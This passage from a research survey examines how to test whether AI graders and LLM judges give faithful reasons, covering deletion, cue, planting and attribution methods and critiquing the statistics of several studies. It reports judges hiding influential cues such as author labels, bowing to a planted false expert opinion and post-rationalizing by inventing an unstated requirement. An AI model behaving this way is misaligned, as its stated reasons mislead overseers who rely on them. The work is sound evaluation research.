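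Pawar and colleagues also tried blanking out client features instead of replacing them. This lowered the necessity scores for the first, second and third citations from 0.62, 0.44 and 0.32 to 0.53, 0.34 and 0.25. The order stayed the same, so the finding that earlier citations tend to matter more doesn't depend on how they changed the profile, although the exact scores do.

The objection about prior knowledge has good evidence behind it. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), models sometimes did as well or better on linguistic puzzles after the researchers had deleted information needed to solve them, presumably because they had seen the puzzles in training. Basu and Chakraborty allow for this by measuring what the model does with an empty input:

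$$NSR = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

This gives the share of the text's effect on the score that remains when the grader sees only the cited part. Suppose a grader gives the full essay a 4, the trial sentence alone a 3 and a blank page a 1. The sentence preserves two of the three points that the text earned. If the grader instead gives a blank page a 3, the text earned one point and the sentence preserves none of it.

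Changing a passage can be more informative than deleting it. If the sentence about the trial is deleted, a grader may still score the essay as if the student had some evidence. That is less likely if the sentence now says that visits to shops fell by 12 per cent, which undermines the student's argument. Prior knowledge is also less of a problem with an unpublished essay than with a famous puzzle, because the grader can't have seen the essay in training.

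Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged output can be evidence against an explanation. If a model cites certain words as the basis for its answer but gives the same answer without them, those words may not have been the real basis. The main alternative explanation is that other passages provide the same evidence, and deleting passages in combination can help rule this out.

Sometimes an unchanged score shows that the grader pays too little attention to the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined a judge that decides whether answers in medical conversations meet a given criterion. The researchers reversed the answer and kept the conversation and criterion fixed, which should have reversed the verdict but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The wording of the criterion alone also helped to predict the judge's decisions. When a judge gives the same verdict on opposite answers,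 a quotation from either answer is unlikely to be the real reason for it.

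## Adding irrelevant cues and checking whether the grader mentions them

Deletion tests start from the evidence a grader cites, so they can easily miss influences it leaves out. Researchers can look for those omissions with a cue test. They add information that should not affect the score, then check whether it does and whether the grader's rationale mentions it.

### How a cue test works

Suppose an AI grader has to choose between the high-street essay and a rival. A researcher runs the comparison twice, with the same essays, rubric and instructions. The first time, she labels the high-street essay as written by a professor and the rival as written by a school pupil. The second time, she swaps the labels. If the grader picks the "professor's" essay both times, the labels probably decided the verdict, as long as the grader rarely changes its verdict when an identical comparison is repeated.

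She then reads the two rationales. The first might praise the 12 per cent figure and the second the rival's treatment of opposing arguments. If neither mentions the professor, the grader has left out something that affected its verdict.

However, this doesn't show that the 12 per cent figure had no influence. Suppose the grader in effect awards one point for the figure and two for the professor label. The high-street essay wins by 3 to 0 when it has the label and loses by 2 to 1 when the other essay has it. The figure was worth a point both times, so the grader cited a real influence in its first rationale but omitted a larger one. The researcher would have to change the figure to find out whether it mattered.

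Passing the test doesn't prove that a grader's citations are faithful either, because a grader that ignores cues about professors may still reward length. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat indifference to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

Most studies report how often the verdict changes and how often the rationale mentions the cue. These two rates can mislead if the researcher doesn't check whether they concern the same cases. Here are two imaginary graders, each tested on 100 pairs of essays:

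| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the label changed the verdict | 30 | 30 |
| Mentions of the label in those pairs | 20 | 0 |
| Mentions of the label in the other 70 pairs | 0 | 20 |
| Overall mention rate | 20% | 20% |

Grader A's explanations cite the label as an influence in two thirds of the cases where it affected the score. Grader B's explanations never do in such cases, even though both graders mention the label equally often overall.

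### History of the test

The design comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models often relied on cues in the prompt and left them out of that reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the finding to newer reasoning models, which seldom included the hints that had influenced their answers.

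Later work uses stricter definitions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They had a language model suggest attributes that might matter and rewrite each application to strengthen or remove one of them. An attribute counted as a hidden bias only if it pushed decisions in a consistent direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Merely repeating the attribute didn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant did.

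Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Both citations of the ratio were correct, but the ratio can't explain why the decisions differed.

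Models sometimes mention such influences. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates with better Spanish by 4 percentage points and usually didn't mention it. The other six models cited Spanish ability too often for it to count as hidden, so the researchers excluded that attribute for them.

### Labels for authors and dates

*The Judge Who Never Admits* applies the test to six LLM judges. Each judge compared two answers to a factual question from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by Reddit users, or two short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The researchers drew 100 pairs from each dataset. They gave each text a label stating a source, a date, or an author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, had the judge choose the better text, then swapped the labels and asked again.

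Each judge chose between two texts, one labelled as from 1950 and the other as from 2025. The table shows how many percentage points the labels shifted each judge's choices towards the "2025" text, and how often the judge mentioned the date in its reasons.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Mentions, factual answers | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
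| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Labelling authors as educated or uneducated caused the largest shift in the study, moving Qwen3's choices between stories by 74 points. Qwen3 mentioned education in 13% of its reasons. Gender labels had little effect, and no judge mentioned them.

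The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but its tables report how often a judge chose the first text when it was labeled "2025" minus how often it chose that text when it was labeled "1950". Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

The researchers ran each comparison only once, at temperature zero, and judges can be inconsistent even at that setting. A net figure reduces this problem because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel. Such changes are unlikely to explain a shift of 30 points, but they could easily explain the shifts for gender, which range from −6 to +4.

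The mention rates cover every rationale, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. This doesn't matter for GPT-4o's 0%, because a judge that never mentions the date can't have mentioned it when it affected the verdict. Qwen3's 57%, or about 114 of 200 rationales, is much less informative. If the verdict changed on only 32 pairs, the other 68 pairs produced 136 rationales, enough to contain every mention of the date. Qwen3 could have mentioned the date in all of the rationales for the pairs where the verdict changed, or in none of them.

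Other evidence also suggests that Qwen3's mentions are a poor guide to what influences it. On the factual answers, it mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. That is a net figure and could hide changes in both directions, so ethnicity may still have had an influence. But an auditor who relied on the mentions would rate ethnicity as nearly as important as the date, which the measured shifts don't support.

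Some of the omissions are less surprising given the prompt, which asks the judge to give its choice first and then briefly explain why that response is better. The prompt doesn't ask what influenced the choice, and few people would give "it has a 2025 label" as a reason a story is better. A judge that writes its reasons first might mention the label more often.

The date may also be relevant to a factual answer. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, so a sensible judge might consider the date. But it should then say so, and four of the six judges never mentioned the date.

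All six models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current judges. The difference between the two datasets is probably more lasting. Averaged over all the labels, shifts were larger for stories (23 points against 18) and mentions were rarer (2% against 10%). A judge can often easily find something to praise in either of two decent stories, so it can justify almost any choice without mentioning the label.

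### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open models on 1,000 pairs of document summaries. They compared five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** one summary has the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", meaning an older type of summarizer.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that convey no information about quality.
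- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can change its verdict.

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so even the "true" labels described a difference that didn't exist. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The paper measures label-following with a ratio:

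$$\text{LAO} = \frac{\text{LDS}}{\text{LDS} + \text{OLS} + \text{TS} + \varepsilon}$$

LDS is the increase, compared with the blind condition, in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label supposedly favours. OLS is the increase for the other summary, and TS is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With an ordinary prompt, the ratio was 1.00 for every judge under true labels and about 0 under flipped ones. The judges had no way to tell true labels from flipped ones, so it would be odd if they followed the true ones completely and ignored the flipped ones, as these ratios seem to suggest.

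The raw counts suggest a different explanation. They show how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

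All five judges preferred summary 1 in both conditions. If they were following the "LLM" label, they should have switched to summary 2 when the label moved there. The formula counts their preference for summary 1 as following the label in the first condition and resisting it in the second. One plausible explanation is that the mere presence of labels made the judges favour whichever summary came first. According to the paper, the order of the summaries was randomized, which should rule this out, but several of its tables describe "1" and "2" as fixed labels.

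The ratio also exaggerates small effects. These judges never declared a tie with the ordinary prompt, so any gain for one summary was an equal loss for the other. The ratio could therefore only be close to 1 or 0. A judge that changed one verdict in 1,000 would score about the same as one that changed 500.

The Reveal-After results are also hard to attribute to the labels. Mistral chose summary 1 every time, whether the labels were flipped or true. Yet when it saw the flipped labels first and the true ones afterwards, it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

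The experiment shows that adding uninformative labels can drastically change these judges' verdicts, but it does not show that the judges treated the labels as true. When both summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie in at least 97.6% of cases, despite the labels.

The paper's other main finding is that misleading labels changed the explanations even when they left the verdict alone. To measure this, the researchers turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

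$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where $\cos(x, y)$ is the similarity between explanations $x$ and $y$. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The paper reports an average drift of about 0.75 to 0.81, which implies a similarity between −0.50 and −0.62.

That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, since texts on a shared topic normally have positive similarity. The researchers may have left out the division by two, in which case the similarity was about 0.2. Or the figures may be the share of explanations whose drift passed some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and the drift with the ordinary prompt was a more believable 0.14 to 0.18. The explanations probably did change, but the reported size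 of the change isn't reliable.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether the explanations leaned towards the favoured label. An explanation scored 1 if its embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 if it was equally close to both. The highest average was about 0.43, for Mistral. An average below 0.5 means that more explanations leaned away from the favoured label than towards it, although the paper presents this result as strong alignment. The measure also doesn't show whether an explanation names the label, so it can't replace reading the rationales and counting mentions.

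A rationale can also refer to a cue indirectly, by presenting it as a merit. In the padding experiment, Tapwal and colleagues expected judges to reward the extra length and call it "detail", which a count of mentions of "length" would miss. With the ordinary prompt, padding moved between 4% and 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30–55% of explanations used language that matched the cue. The paper also tests a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge write down its evidence before scoring.

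### Earlier scores and expert opinions

Labels such as "written in 1950" are rare in practice, but judges often see other people's or models' opinions of the work. In a system that revises a text until it is good enough, the score from the last round may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores affect new ones. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either without any history or with a note that gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers picked the prior scores at random from below the pass mark of 4, so these scores carried no information about the text.

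The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature, so random variation is a much smaller problem here than in the single-run studies. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points as a result.

For one story, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% without the note and almost 0% with it. Its score barely depended on whether the note gave a prior score of 1.0 or 3.9. The researchers didn't test a note with an irrelevant number, which might have had the same effect, so it isn't clear that the judge was responding to the prior score itself.

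The judges also wrote rationales, but Kapetanovic and colleagues analysed only the scores and decisions. Their study provides much better evidence than the label studies that a cue can change a score, but it provides no evidence on whether judges mention the cue.

Newer judges' explanations sometimes openly give the irrelevant cue as a reason for the verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code and inspect files to check whether another AI agent has completed a task. The researchers added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. They ran each version three times and took the majority verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named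 a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length, so the expert's supposed opinion mattered more than the extra words.

In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but still failed the work, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Five of the six pieces of evidence it cited indicated that the agent had succeeded, and the sixth was the expert's opinion. The judge's reason was bad, but it cited that reason faithfully, so anyone who read the citation could see what had gone wrong.

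In a more troubling case, an agent had to edit a large file using three distinct, non-empty macros (short recorded commands). Without the note, the judge marked the task 100% complete. With it, the judge found that every stated requirement was met, then speculated that the reviewer had "likely flagged" two of the macros as trivial. It marked the task 88% complete and listed as unmet a requirement that the macros be meaningful, which the task never stated. In the final reasoning quoted in the paper, the judge cites the macros as the problem. The judge seems to have started with the expert's supposed conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it, which is post-rationalization. The judge's notes from earlier in the session show this, but a reader who saw only the list of requirements would probably accept the complaint.

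Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify the overturned verdicts. In 67–75% of those from the two Claude judges, the panel found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note, as in the database case. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

### A record that displaces the documents

Even a cue that a judge should consider can have too much influence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher keeps an exact record of which RFC replaces which.

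In one example, the question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of October 2026. The answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011. The judge sees the title, date and abstract of that document and of RFC 6342, which replaced it a month later under the same title. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge has to infer it.

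The judge may also see a line from a record of amendments. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". They counted an error as caught only if the judge said a later document had replaced the cited one. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the "in force" line | Missed without any comment | Line plus a warning that the record is incomplete |
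|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it, although it saw the same documents both times. Random variation can't explain drops this large. When the researchers re-ran a large batch of prompts, no judge's scores changed on more than 12 of its 1,152 items. They also repeated the experiment with a different random half of the record missing, and again every judge missed errors it had caught without the record and caught no new ones.

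A true line in the record also had this effect. When it read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6 of the errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none.

Trusting an official record is reasonable, and it prevented some errors. Some RFCs update an older one without replacing it, and judges that saw only the documents sometimes mistook these updates for replacements. GPT-5.5 made this mistake in 8 of 48 cases without the record and in none with it. Gemini had identified 23 of the 24 replacements from the documents alone, but with the record it passed 23 outdated citations. Its fault was failing to mention any conflict between the record and the documents.

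The reply format partly explains this silence. It called only for a list of problems and had no category for a disagreement between the record and the documents, so Shah and colleagues added one. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often noticed the conflict but had no obvious place to report it. Gemma used it three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never, so the missing category doesn't explain the silence of those three.

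When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, but the false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 mistook 8 of the 48 updates for replacements, as many as when it had no record, although the record was right about all of them. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two against each other in each case.

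## Planting text to see whether citations move

In a planting test, researchers copy a few words into a passage that doesn't deserve a citation, run the grader again and see whether its citation moves there. If it does, the grader may be choosing citations by matching words. A cue test instead checks whether the grader mentions something that changed its verdict.

The method comes from research on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and it needs some changes before it can work on graders.

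### Support and use

Most checks on cited answers test only whether the cited source supports the statement, often with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this "corroborative" attribution and distinguishes it from "contributive" attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the statement. If a model misreads a document and writes something false, a corroborative method finds no supporting source, but a contributive method should find the misread document.

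Wallat and colleagues used planting to look for citations that a model had attached without relying on the source. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers, on real users' questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. The test had four steps:

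1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

| Document that received the planted words | How often the model cited it |
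|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from one model, one dataset and documents altered to attract citations, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also seems to leave out many cases, since the original statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. The 12% is 116 out of 936 cases, although the researchers planted words in 1,344. The researchers also didn't report how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words.

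### Four words about Heath Ledger

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with that comparison added. In their main example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. They gave it five passages and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him.

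Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the model's answer, to the end and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

They chose the words by a fixed rule, taking the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most characters. To score the result, they found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They tried three variants of the test, planting the words in:

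- **an uncited passage**, which the search had retrieved but the answer had not cited (their main measure);
- **a passage cited elsewhere**, which the answer had cited for a different sentence;
- **a foreign passage**, taken from another question and swapped in for an uncited one.

For each variant, they compared the result with a control, which was the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is

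$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

where each $P$ is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage in question. The results for Qwen were:

| Dataset | Uncited passage | Foreign passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

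The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web pages. Since the effect varies so much between datasets, a rate from one is weak evidence of how the model will behave on another.

For uncited passages, the control rate was zero by design. Removing the planted words restored the original prompt, and the model was set to always pick the most likely next word, so it repeated its original answer. This control therefore can't show how often adding four irrelevant words would have moved the citation, which would require a sham edit to measure.

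An uncited passage may also support the answer. For 186 of the 499 questions from Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same document, so a citation could move from one good source to another. This is much less likely with foreign passages, which models cited in only 17 of 7,625 cases without planted words. The 10.8 points for foreign passages are therefore stronger evidence of word matching than the 14.0 points for uncited ones.

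The control made the biggest difference for passages cited elsewhere. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, Qwen cited the altered passage in 79–90% of cases, but it cited the same passage in 100% of cases without the planted words. The raw rate was high because the researchers had selected passages that the original answer already cited, so it isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

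Subtracting the control gives an effect of −10 to −21 points. The rate started at 100% and could only fall, so the negative effect doesn't show that planted words repel citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the effect was 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the planted statement itself, so this flaw doesn't explain their 55%.

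A control is harder to run on a model that doesn't always pick the most likely word. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved transcripts of GPT-5.4 searching the web and had the model write its final answer again from each one. In 15% of cases, the model changed whether it cited a particular document, a rate about as large as the biggest effect in the table above. A planting test on such a model therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the planted words.

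### Training a model to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They studied three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers had all started from the same Qwen model and trained it with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its final answer.

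The training did not detectably improve citation faithfulness. On Natural Questions, planting moved 14.0% of the original model's citations and 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' citations. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse. On RAGTruth, planting moved 5.9% of R-Search's citations, compared with 2.9% of the original model's.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed smaller improvements. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches, so they might cite differently in normal use.

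The result is unsurprising because the rewards never depended on which passage the model cited. A grader trained only to match human marks would have the same gap, since it could earn full reward for a correct mark whatever passage it quoted.

### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that a passage's wording can lead a model to cite it, but not that the model hadn't used the passage it cited first. Qwen could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times, then chosen a citation by looking for a passage that contained the words of its answer. In that case, only the first citation would have identified the real source.

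Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited passage 4 because it was following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages. After the edit, passage 4 did contain the words of the answer. It also mentioned the Joker just before the planted words, so a reader could take it for a garbled statement that Ledger plays him. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

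Evidence from a model's internal activity makes it more plausible that answering and citing are separate processes. In one experiment from *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of this activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

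The decision to cite seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal activity at the answer word was not among the strongest influences, though one might expect it to matter most if the model cited a document because it had used it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose citations in parallel with its answer. However, they studied one small model and didn't trace how it produced the answers, so they couldn't test how far the two processes overlap.

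Changing a fact in the retrieved passages is a more direct way to test whether a model used them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced every instance in the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. After one such edit, a model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, so it had used the passages. In another case, the edited passages gave 1952 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model still cited them but wrote the correct year, 1977, which it had presumably memorized.

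Six models answered from memory in 1.2–15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the Ledger example, did so in 8.2% of cases, and in 4.6% when the false date was only two to five years from the true one. Planting text moved 14.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations on Natural Questions. Because that share is higher, some of the moved citations probably belonged to answers that did come from the passages, although the two studies used different questions and prompts.

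The presence of a citation did not help identify answers that came from memory. In the four largest models, 89–100% of these answers had a citation, about the same as for answers that came from the passages.

### Hiding a citation and asking where it belongs

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested citations by hiding them. They gave language models 100 political claims, each with a verdict and numbered passages of evidence, and had them write explanations that cited the passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The explanation cited passage 9, which said that Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares.

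The researchers removed the citations to one passage from each explanation. They then showed people that passage and asked which sentences should cite it. This is citation masking and recovery. If $C$ is the set of sentences that originally cited the passage and $A$ is the set that the person chose, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

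Suppose only one sentence cited passage 9, and a person chose that sentence and one other. Precision $P$ is 1/2 because half of the choices were right, recall $R$ is 1 because the person found every original citation, and $F_1$ is about 0.67. The best average $F_1$ in the human evaluation was 0.74, which GPT-4 achieved with evidence it had selected itself.

A high score means that readers would put the citations where the model put them. It doesn't show that the evidence influenced the verdict, and in this experiment the evidence couldn't have, because the researchers supplied the verdict in advance. A grader that is given a grade and then finds quotations to fit it could score equally well.

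### Estimating which passages drove an output

Contributive methods ignore the model's own citations and estimate each passage's influence by experiment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, also called ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Create random versions of it, in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out.
3. For each version, calculate the probability $p$ that the model would write its original response.
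4. Find the weights that best predict these probabilities from the sentences present.

The prediction has the form

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

where $d$ is the number of sentences, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated influence of sentence $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The left-hand side rescales the probability, which can only lie between 0 and 1, so that it can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This reduces the number of versions needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the response.

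The same approach could work on a score if the grader's average mark replaced the left-hand side. The high-street essay, for example, gets a 4 with the trial, the survey or both, and a 2 with neither. Single deletions miss both influences because removing either one leaves the score at 4. Fitting weights to all four versions, without the LASSO penalty, gives each a weight of one point. The fit predicts 4.5 rather than 4 for the essay with both, but it correctly shows that both matter.

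A newer method has a mathematical guarantee of accuracy but lacks this advantage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of deleting each token on its own, so it would still find that neither the trial nor the survey had any influence. Measuring these effects directly takes one model run per token. With this method, the number of runs needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the text. The method applies to any single number calculated from a model, so in principle it could analyse a score. But it requires access to the model's internals, its guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly when parts of the text are gradually suppressed, and the researchers tried it only on a model with one billion parameters.

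*One Fact, Many Places* handles repeated evidence by searching for the copies first. A model writes down the fact that a passage provides, finds other passages that might establish it, and checks each one. The researchers then cover them all at once. In one test, the search found a copy for 21 of 29 questions whose evidence appeared more than once. But it looks for the same fact, so it wouldn't group the trial with the survey, which provide different facts that satisfy the same criterion.

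*Tokengeist* (2026) reports that each use of ContextCite required running the model 64 times over a conversation, while methods based on attention, a model's internal weighting of earlier text, required one run. The attention-based methods were also better at locating the relevant text in conversations with AI agents.

A model's own knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared attribution scores before and after training models on some documents. With three of the four methods, including ContextCite, passages tended to get lower scores once the model had learned their content. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault because the passages still support the answer. But by Cohen-Wang's definition, a low score is correct if the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

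Both sides are partly right, because a low score can mean either that the model ignored the passage or that it used the passage but could also have answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to tell whether answers came from memory or from the passages, and it did no better than chance. As with deletion tests, this is less of a problem when the text is an unpublished essay.

### From answers to scores

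An answer like "Heath Ledger" can appear in a passage about Batman, but a score of 4 shares no wording with the essay. Any planted words would have to come from the rubric or the grader's rationale, which describe the evidence instead of repeating it.

A score also usually depends on many passages. If a citation moves from the trial to the survey, both might have influenced the score, and then neither citation would be false. Planted text also becomes part of the work being graded. Good evidence should raise the score, and a stray sentence might lower it. A planting test for graders therefore has to measure changes in the score as well as in the citation.

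### A proposed planting test for graders

The following design is a proposal and not a published test. Suppose a grader gives the high-street essay a 4 for "supports the main claim with specific evidence", praises its "measured result" and quotes the sentence about the trial. A researcher adds one of two sentences to a different paragraph:

- **Echo:** "Residents rightly expect specific evidence and measured results."
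- **Sham:** "Residents rightly expect regular buses and clean pavements."

The echo repeats words from the rubric and the rationale but provides no evidence. The sham has the same length and structure without those words. The researcher also weakens the trial sentence in half of the versions, so that it says only "During the 2019 trial, people kept visiting the shops." This gives four versions, and the grader scores each one 20 times in new sessions. Imaginary results might look like this:

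| Trial sentence | Added sentence | Mean score | Runs that cite the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sham | 3.9 | 0 of 20 |
| Original | Echo | 3.9 | 7 of 20 |
| Weakened | Sham | 3.2 | 1 of 20 |
| Weakened | Echo | 3.2 | 13 of 20 |

With the original trial sentence, the grader cites the echo in 35% of runs and never cites the sham. The echo doesn't change the score, so it is a poor explanation for the score. Weakening the trial sentence lowers the score by 0.7 points, so the sentence the grader first cited did influence the score. A researcher who recorded only that the citation moved could have dismissed that first citation.

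Conversely, a grader might ignore the echo and quote the trial sentence every time, yet still give a 3.9 when that sentence is weakened. Its citations would be stable but probably unfaithful. If other evidence, such as the survey, could also support the mark, the citations might still be faithful, and the researcher needs to weaken both pieces of evidence to check.

Earlier studies that planted or edited text suggest two precautions. Khan and Bhuyan always planted words at the end of a passage, so they couldn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of their position. The researcher should therefore vary where the added sentence goes. Abbas and colleagues at first changed values in the body of each passage but not in its title, where the model could still read the true value. After they corrected this, Qwen2.5-7B's apparent rate of answering from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.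 So if the essay repeats the 12 per cent figure in its conclusion, the researcher has to remove it there too.

She would also need many essays, since a single essay might contain an unusually tempting paragraph. Where the citation moved, she should have human markers read the rationale to check whether the grader mistook the echo for specific evidence or correctly quoted it as an example of an unsupported claim.

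## Whether the written reasons steer the score

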